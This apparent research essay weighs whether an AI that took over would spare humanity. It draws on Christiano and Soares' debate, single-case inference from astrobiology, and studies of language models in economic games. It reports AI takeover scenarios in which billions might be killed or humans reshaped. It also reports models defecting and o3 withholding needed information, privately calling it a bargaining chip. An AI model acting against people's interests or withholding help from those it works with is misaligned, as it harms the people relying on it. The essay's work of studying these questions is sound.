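The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had answered an earlier version of this argument in a 2023 online discussion with Soares. Christiano thought that if AI systems took over, there was about a 50% chance that they would kill billions of people. But he thought Soares and Yudkowsky were far too confident that such systems wouldn't be kind enough to spend even a trillionth of their resources on leaving humans alone.

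One reason to discount the human case is that people may have picked out kindness because they happen to have it. For example, if humans noticed that they liked art and asked whether aliens did too, they would be asking about art only because they were unusual in liking it. Christiano replied that any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would want to know whether the AI would spare it. That question doesn't depend on what humans are like, so the answer in the human case is a fair observation.

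Christiano also used Yudkowsky's list of causes to argue against his conclusion. By Christiano's count, Yudkowsky had named about ten features that made humans kind, including the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to understand others, and religion. Christiano saw no reason to think that humans had an unusually favourable set of such features. If ten unrelated accidents pushed one species towards kindness, other species probably had accidents of their own that did the same. And because many separate influences tend to average out, having many causes should make species more alike in kindness.

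Soares restated the argument to check his understanding. In his restatement, humans are the only minds anyone has seen, and they care a little about weaker creatures, so we might start with a probability of about 50% that the next kind of mind will too. Pointing out how much this kindness depended on human history might lower the probability to 10%, but it shouldn't lower it to 0.1%, especially when the amount of kindness in question is so small.

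Going from 50% to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, while going to 0.1% takes a ratio of 999. One way to justify 0.1% would be to show that kindness requires ten independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met, since (1/2)^10 is about 0.1%. Three such conditions would give 12.5%. To defend the lower figure, a critic therefore has to show that many of the causes on the list were necessary, not just that they contributed.

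### Do many causes average out?

A simple model shows when Christiano is right about averaging. Suppose a species' kindness is the sum of k independent influences, each of which has an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The total has an average of kμ and a standard deviation of σ√k, so its spread relative to its average is

σ√k / kμ = σ / (μ√k)

If μ and σ are both 1, a single influence gives an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so a species with no kindness is one standard deviation below average. Ten influences give an average of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a species with no kindness is more than three standard deviations below average. The variance has risen from 1 to 10, but the standard deviation has fallen from 100% of the average to 32%, which is what matters for estimating how many species have almost no kindness.

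The result depends on μ being positive. If influences are as likely to reduce concern for others as to increase it, the average total stays at zero however many there are, and about half of all species will be below zero. A list of what made humans kind can't show whether μ is positive, because whoever compiled it was looking for influences that increased kindness. Christiano acknowledged that such a list would favour the causes most relevant to humans, but thought it would be easy to list ten more.

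Averaging also works less well when the influences are correlated. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the relative spread for ten influences is 74% instead of 32%, and adding more influences can't bring it below about 71%. The same limit applies to how much we can learn from related species. The causes that Yudkowsky and Soares describe seem correlated. Our ancestors relied on empathy and on blurred feelings of kinship partly because they weren't yet clever enough to calculate. Any species that becomes intelligent gradually will pass through such a stage, which is a reason to expect kindness in evolved aliens, but an engineered mind might skip that stage.

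The way the causes combine matters even more. Suppose there are ten possible causes of kindness, and each is present in 20% of species.

| What kindness requires | Share of species that are kind |
|---|---|
| Any one of ten independent causes | 89% |
| Any one of ten causes that always occur together | 20% |
| At least five of ten independent causes | 3% |
| All ten independent causes | 0.00001% |

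Christiano's argument fits the top row, and an extreme version of the contingency argument fits the bottom one. Finding all ten causes in humans wouldn't tell us which row is correct. Biologists could learn more by looking for species that lack some of the causes and checking whether they are still kind.

The answer may also depend on how much kindness we are trying to explain. A little sympathy for a suffering animal might need only one cause, while concern for every creature that can suffer may need several to act in sequence. For example, a preacher who says that strangers matter as much as neighbours will have little success with people who don't care about their neighbours.

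Christiano found one opposing argument persuasive. Natural selection shaped human motives mostly before our ancestors were very intelligent, and kindness might have disappeared if selection had continued once they could calculate their own advantage. Engineers, however, keep training a machine as it becomes more intelligent. Christiano thought this continued training would remove kindness only if being kind put the machine at a disadvantage during training.

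### How narrow is the target?

Soares objected that "kindness" makes a very specific motive sound simple. There are many ways to care about what weaker creatures want, and most might be bad for the creatures. A powerful mind might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful survived. It might satisfy what they want now and ignore what they would want if they understood more. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

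He also doubted that humans are kind in the sense Christiano meant. He thought that if people met a young alien species, they would be more likely to teach it the meaning of friendship than to help it get what it already wanted. If he is right, humanity counts as a failure instead of a success, and Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 1/3, instead of 2/3. An estimate based on a single case therefore depends heavily on how that case is classified.

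Christiano replied that ordinary kindness is less fragile than this. If people were trying to help some creatures and the creatures hated the help, most people would try something else. A mind doesn't have to solve a deep philosophical problem to see that the creatures would rather not die. This is a good reply about whether humans would survive, because killing everyone obviously goes against their wishes, but it is weaker about whether they would have a future they would be glad of. The exchange moved Soares a little, and he came to think there was at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI with arbitrary goals would keep people alive and reshape them to suit itself instead of killing them.

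Oliver Habryka, who also took part, suggested that kindness might not last. A mind that reflected for long enough, or grew powerful enough, might decide that being kind didn't mean giving special weight to creatures that already existed, and might replace them with others it thought better. Christiano answered that this was a prediction about humans as much as about machines, and he didn't expect people to lose nearly all their concern for existing creatures if they had time to think. We have observed only one civilisation, at too early a stage to have gone through that process, so humans are weak evidence about what a far more powerful mind would want.

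### Life on Earth as a single case

Astrobiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how likely life is to begin on a suitable planet, because Earth is the only planet on which anyone has found life. They have carefully studied what a sample of one can establish.

Carter pointed out that observers were bound to find life on their own planet. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, compare this to sleeping while someone draws red and white balls from an urn and wakes you only when a white one appears. You will see a white ball whether nearly all the balls are white or only a few are.

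Balbi and Lingam calculated what life on Earth implies about the probability that life begins, using three priors. The optimistic prior is uniform in that probability, as in Laplace's rule. The agnostic prior gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, and the pessimistic prior favours tiny values. The table shows the lower bound on the probability at 95% confidence for each prior. They didn't consider values below 10^−15.

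| Prior | Before the observation | After it, with 10 habitable planets in the galaxy | After it, with 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 4.9% | 11% | 4.9% |
| Agnostic | 5.4 × 10^−15 | 1.5% | 1.0 × 10^−7 |
| Pessimistic | 1.0 × 10^−15 | 5.1 × 10^−15 | 2.5 × 10^−15 |

Optimists and pessimists about how likely life is to begin keep roughly the same views. Only agnostics learn much, and they learn less if there are many habitable planets, because life could then be very unlikely on each and still begin somewhere.

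As a single case, human kindness may be better evidence than life on Earth because observers could have lacked kindness, just as they could have lacked echolocation. This reasoning fails if a cultural filter ruled out observers without kindness.

Astrobiologists also have an extra clue, which is that life began early in Earth's history. This suggests that it begins easily, but there is another selection effect to allow for. If it usually takes several billion years for simple organisms to evolve into scientists, then scientists will always find that life on their planet began early. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how much of the clue survives. If life begins easily, it was almost certain to appear soon after Earth became habitable. If it hardly ever begins, then on a planet with observers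 it is equally likely to have begun at any time that left long enough for them to evolve. The likelihood ratio in favour of easy beginnings is therefore about

Δt₂ / Δt₁

where Δt₁ is the longest that life could have taken to appear on Earth and Δt₂ is the longest it could have taken if observers were to exist by now. With favourable assumptions, these are 0.2 and 3 billion years, and the ratio is 15. With cautious ones, they are 0.8 and 0.9 billion years, and the ratio is only 1.1.

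Even with the ratio of 15, the prior mattered more than the evidence. Spiegel and Turner found that a prior uniform in the rate at which life begins implied that life is common, while one uniform in the average waiting time implied that it is rare. A prior that gave equal weight to each order of magnitude over a limited range still left a 12% chance that life begins less than once in a billion years on a planet like the early Earth. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded in 2002, with 95% confidence, that the chance of life beginning on an Earth-like planet was above 13%. Brewer traced much of their confidence to a uniform prior.

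Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, reduced the role of the prior by comparing just two hypotheses, that life begins quickly on planets like the early Earth and that it begins slowly. The evidence favoured a quick beginning by more than 3 to 1. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, updated the result with earlier dates for the first life. For these dates, the odds in favour of a quick beginning are at least

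T / 2t

where T is the total time for which Earth can support life, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time between the formation of the oceans and the earliest evidence of life.

| Earliest evidence of life | Age in billions of years | t in billions of years | Minimum odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossils left by microbes | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon isotopes in a crystal | 4.1 | 0.3 | 8.7 to 1 |
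| Estimated date of the common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 | 0.2 | 13 to 1 |

The last figure passes the threshold of 10 to 1 that statisticians often use for strong evidence. Kipping warns that the new date may not hold up and that planets like the early Earth may be rare. The result is a likelihood ratio, so people still have to combine it with their prior odds. Someone who thought a quick and a slow beginning equally likely should now be 93% confident that it was quick, but someone who started at 100 to 1 against a quick beginning should be only about 12% confident.

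Researchers still disagree about how to handle the selection effect. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) argues that we should judge how likely life was from the standpoint of the young Earth before life appeared. Earth was then an ordinary lifeless planet, so on this view, the later appearance of life there is strong evidence that life arises easily. The weakness of this argument is that we chose to consider the young Earth only because life arose there. Brewer and colleagues are more cautious. They show that a formula from Brewer's 2008 paper is compatible with one from Kipping's 2020 paper, although the two had seemed to conflict. Brewer's formula uses only the date when life began, while Kipping's also uses the date when humans appeared. When they combine both dates with the fact that observers exist, they find that life could still be very rare.

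Timing is weaker evidence about kindness. Spiegel and Turner remark that the late arrival of radio on Earth might be a weak sign that radio technology is rare, and one could say the same about concern for all living things, since Mozi and the Buddha taught within the last 1% of our species' history. But writing is only about 5,000 years old, and nobody knows whether people held such views before they could record them. Simpler forms of concern, such as comforting a companion after a fight, are probably much older than our species.

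A second case would be far more informative than better dates for the first. Spiegel and Turner point out that we were bound to find life on our own planet, but not anywhere else. If life had begun separately on Mars, very low estimates of how often it begins would become much less plausible. Similarly, the human case raises the estimate from the weak 1% prior to 34%. If we found a second civilisation and it was kind, the estimate would rise to about 50%, and if it was unkind, the estimate would fall to about 26%. But the second case would have to be independent. We would learn little about how easily life begins from microbes that had travelled to Mars from Earth on a meteorite. The same is true of a mind that had learned its kindness from humans, since it would be weak evidence of how often kindness arises without them.

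## Language models as cases outside biological evolution

Natural selection didn't shape language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they could in principle show whether intelligence leads to kindness in minds that didn't evolve. But they learn by predicting human writing, and their developers then train them to be helpful and avoid harm. A model that behaves kindly may have copied its kindness from people or acquired it because its developers rewarded it.

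Kind models are therefore weaker evidence about the linking claim than unkind ones. Suppose Anna thinks a capable model has a 95% chance of behaving kindly if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false, since its developers will train it to be kind either way. If the model turns out to be kind, her probability that the claim is true rises from 25% to only 26%, but if it turns out to be unkind, her probability falls to 14%. She can learn most from experiments in which capability might fail to bring cooperation.

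### Reasoning models in economic games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University compared pairs of models from five developers. In each pair, one model answers directly and the other is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers and so does better on hard problems.

In their prisoner's dilemma, a model could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200. In the public goods game, four players could each put 100 points into a pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. A contributor got back only 50 of its own 100 points, but if all four contributed, each ended with 200. In the dictator game, the model chose how much of its 100 points to give away. Each model played each game 100 times. The arrows run from the model without reasoning to the model with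 reasoning.

| Developer | Models | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good | Share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek | V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |
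| Alibaba | Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% | 50% → 10% |

The reasoning model was less generous in every comparison, though the difference was slight for Claude in the first two games, and DeepSeek's V3 already cooperated little. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740.

Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair learned from similar data, which they couldn't check for separately released models such as GPT-4o and o1. They also didn't tell the models whether the game would continue, so even a gift in the dictator game might have been a strategy for getting something back later.

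### Replications and contrary results

Reasoning models also cooperated less than other models in a longer game. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game in which players could join an institution that let them reward or punish one another. Reasoning models contributed an average of between 5.4 and 12.6 of 20 tokens per round, while the others contributed between 13.7 and 18.7. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, similarly found that GPT-4o cooperated excessively, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximizing its own payoff.

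Among newer models, the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning versions may be disappearing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models in one-round dilemmas. The five more recent ones defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. However, *CoopEval* instructed the models to maximize their own points, so a model that defected was following instructions. When the models could agree on contracts that rewarded cooperation, they achieved 80% of the possible gains from cooperating.

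Without that instruction, newer models don't always cooperate less than older ones. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude 3.5. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones.

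*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive releases, cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8% to 57% in Google's Flash series. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small ones about 40%. Part of this gap may come from the opponents, because the larger models played only against fixed strategies and the small ones also played against other models. But even right after a partner had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%.

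### The same model with more reasoning

Comparing different models mixes the effect of capability with the effects of data, size and training for good conduct. It is better to vary how much a single model reasons. Several of these experiments allow that, as does *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), which tested 12 open-weight models.

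| Model and change | Measure | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to reason in 15 steps | Public goods game | 96% | 33% | Li and Shirado |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking turned on | Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 0% | Li and Shirado |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking turned on | Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 96% | Li and Shirado |
| Qwen3-8B, told to reason step by step | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 1% | Bin Tareaf |
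| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking turned on | Ten cooperation games | 28.5% | 26.5% | Affonso |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking turned on | Ten cooperation games | 39.8% | 39.3% | Affonso |
| o3-mini, low effort raised to high | Share of tokens contributed | 46% | 63% | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues |

More reasoning destroyed cooperation in some models, barely affected it in others and increased it in o3-mini. So greater capability doesn't necessarily bring more cooperation, even in systems trained on human culture. But these results don't show that capability makes models selfish.

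### From moves in a game to motives

A motive to help others shouldn't depend on the order of the options. When Bin Tareaf changed only the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Affonso randomized the order, but Li and Shirado didn't. The amount of history a model sees can matter as much. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), showing models 80 past rounds instead of none cut one model's cooperation from 87% to 25% and left another's at 100%.

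Models may also be reproducing the results of experiments described in their training data. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses it. Normally a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in the altered version the player who refused got 40 points, so it made sense to refuse any lower offer. Only one of the 12 models, the only one trained to reason, used 40 points as its cutoff. Another accepted every offer, including one of 10 points, when refusing would have given it 40.

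A model that misunderstands a game can also seem kind. De Melo and colleagues included a game in which cooperating was best for the player whatever the partner did. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. If the older models couldn't reliably identify the choice that was best for them, their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is poor evidence of deliberate self-sacrifice.

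The last round of a game of known length is more revealing, because the partner has no chance to return a favour. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, well above the 10% to 20% usual among people. This could reflect something like a prosocial drive, or Claude may not have taken into account that its partner could no longer return a favour. If Claude has such a drive, it may come from Anthropic's training.

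Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, studied help that neither harms nor benefits the helper. Ten copies of a model each held pieces of information that the others needed for their tasks, and the researchers told them to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the possible output, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%.

To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99% in the same role. In its private notes, o3 described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although it had no need to bargain. But o3-mini reached only 17% when answering requests, so the large gap between o3 and o3-mini in the main experiment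 isn't good evidence that the more capable model was less willing to help.

Across the eight models tested, the correlation between capability and group output was only 0.16. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction.

### Counting the models

Models from the same developer resemble one another much as related species do. In Affonso's 25 cooperation rates, the variation within and between developers implies a correlation of about 0.23 between two models from the same developer, though seven developers are too few for a precise estimate. At that correlation, the 25 models would be equivalent to about 13 independent ones under the formula for related species, if the developers were independent of one another.

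Language models aren't independent of one another, because developers train them on overlapping collections of human writing with similar methods. Affonso suggests that the shared text explains why the models are so alike in competitive skill, and Tewolde and colleagues speculate that newer models defect alike because developers train them on reasoning that earlier models wrote. Nobody can compare these models to estimate how much they owe to human writing, because all of them learned from it. As a sample of minds that didn't evolve, the models together might count as fewer than two independent cases, like Earth's animals. They also aren't independent of the human case, since they inherited traits from people through text instead of genes.

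Comparing models from the same developer is still useful, just as comparing sister species is. Such comparisons show whether cooperation rises with capability among models of this kind. So far, OpenAI's and Google's models show opposite trends, which suggests that cooperation depends heavily on how a developer trains its models. Lu and colleagues propose using further training to give models either selfish or moral preferences.

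### A cleaner test

A better experiment would use systems that had never learned from human writing or been trained to behave well. They might learn in a simulated world where they had to find food, build shelters and plan ahead. Researchers would train stronger and weaker versions, then repeat the process in several unrelated worlds with different learning methods, so that they could compare more than one family of systems.

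Choosing what to reward is difficult. If a system is rewarded only for its own success, and helping others lowers that success, training will teach it not to help, and its selfishness will provide no evidence about intelligence. The researchers could avoid this by making sure that no system had to choose between helping others and its own success during training. Each system would need to live among others to learn what they were trying to do, but it would first face that choice in the test.

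In the test, the system could give some of its food to a stranger it would never meet again, with nobody watching. In a control condition, the stranger couldn't reach the food, as in the experiments with marmosets. The researchers would also have to check that the weaker systems could tell what the stranger needed, since understanding alone can increase helping. As with pairs of related species, if helping rose with capability in each of six independent families, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

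Existing experiments each meet some of these conditions. In the dictator game, the models really did give something up, but they had learned from human text and might have expected a return. In the information-sharing experiment, the helpers could expect no return, but they gave up nothing by helping and the researchers had told them to cooperate. Testing language models before their developers train them for good conduct would remove one human source of kindness, but the models would still have learned from human writing.

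Some systems learn without human text. Chess programs can learn by playing against themselves, but they have no opportunity to help anyone in chess. Tewolde and colleagues cite work on simpler programs that learn by trial and error in one-round dilemmas and tend to end up defecting. Defecting earns those programs the most reward, so they have the flaw that the cleaner test has to avoid. They are also far less capable than language models outside the games they learned. None of these studies tested a system with broad abilities that had learned nothing from people.
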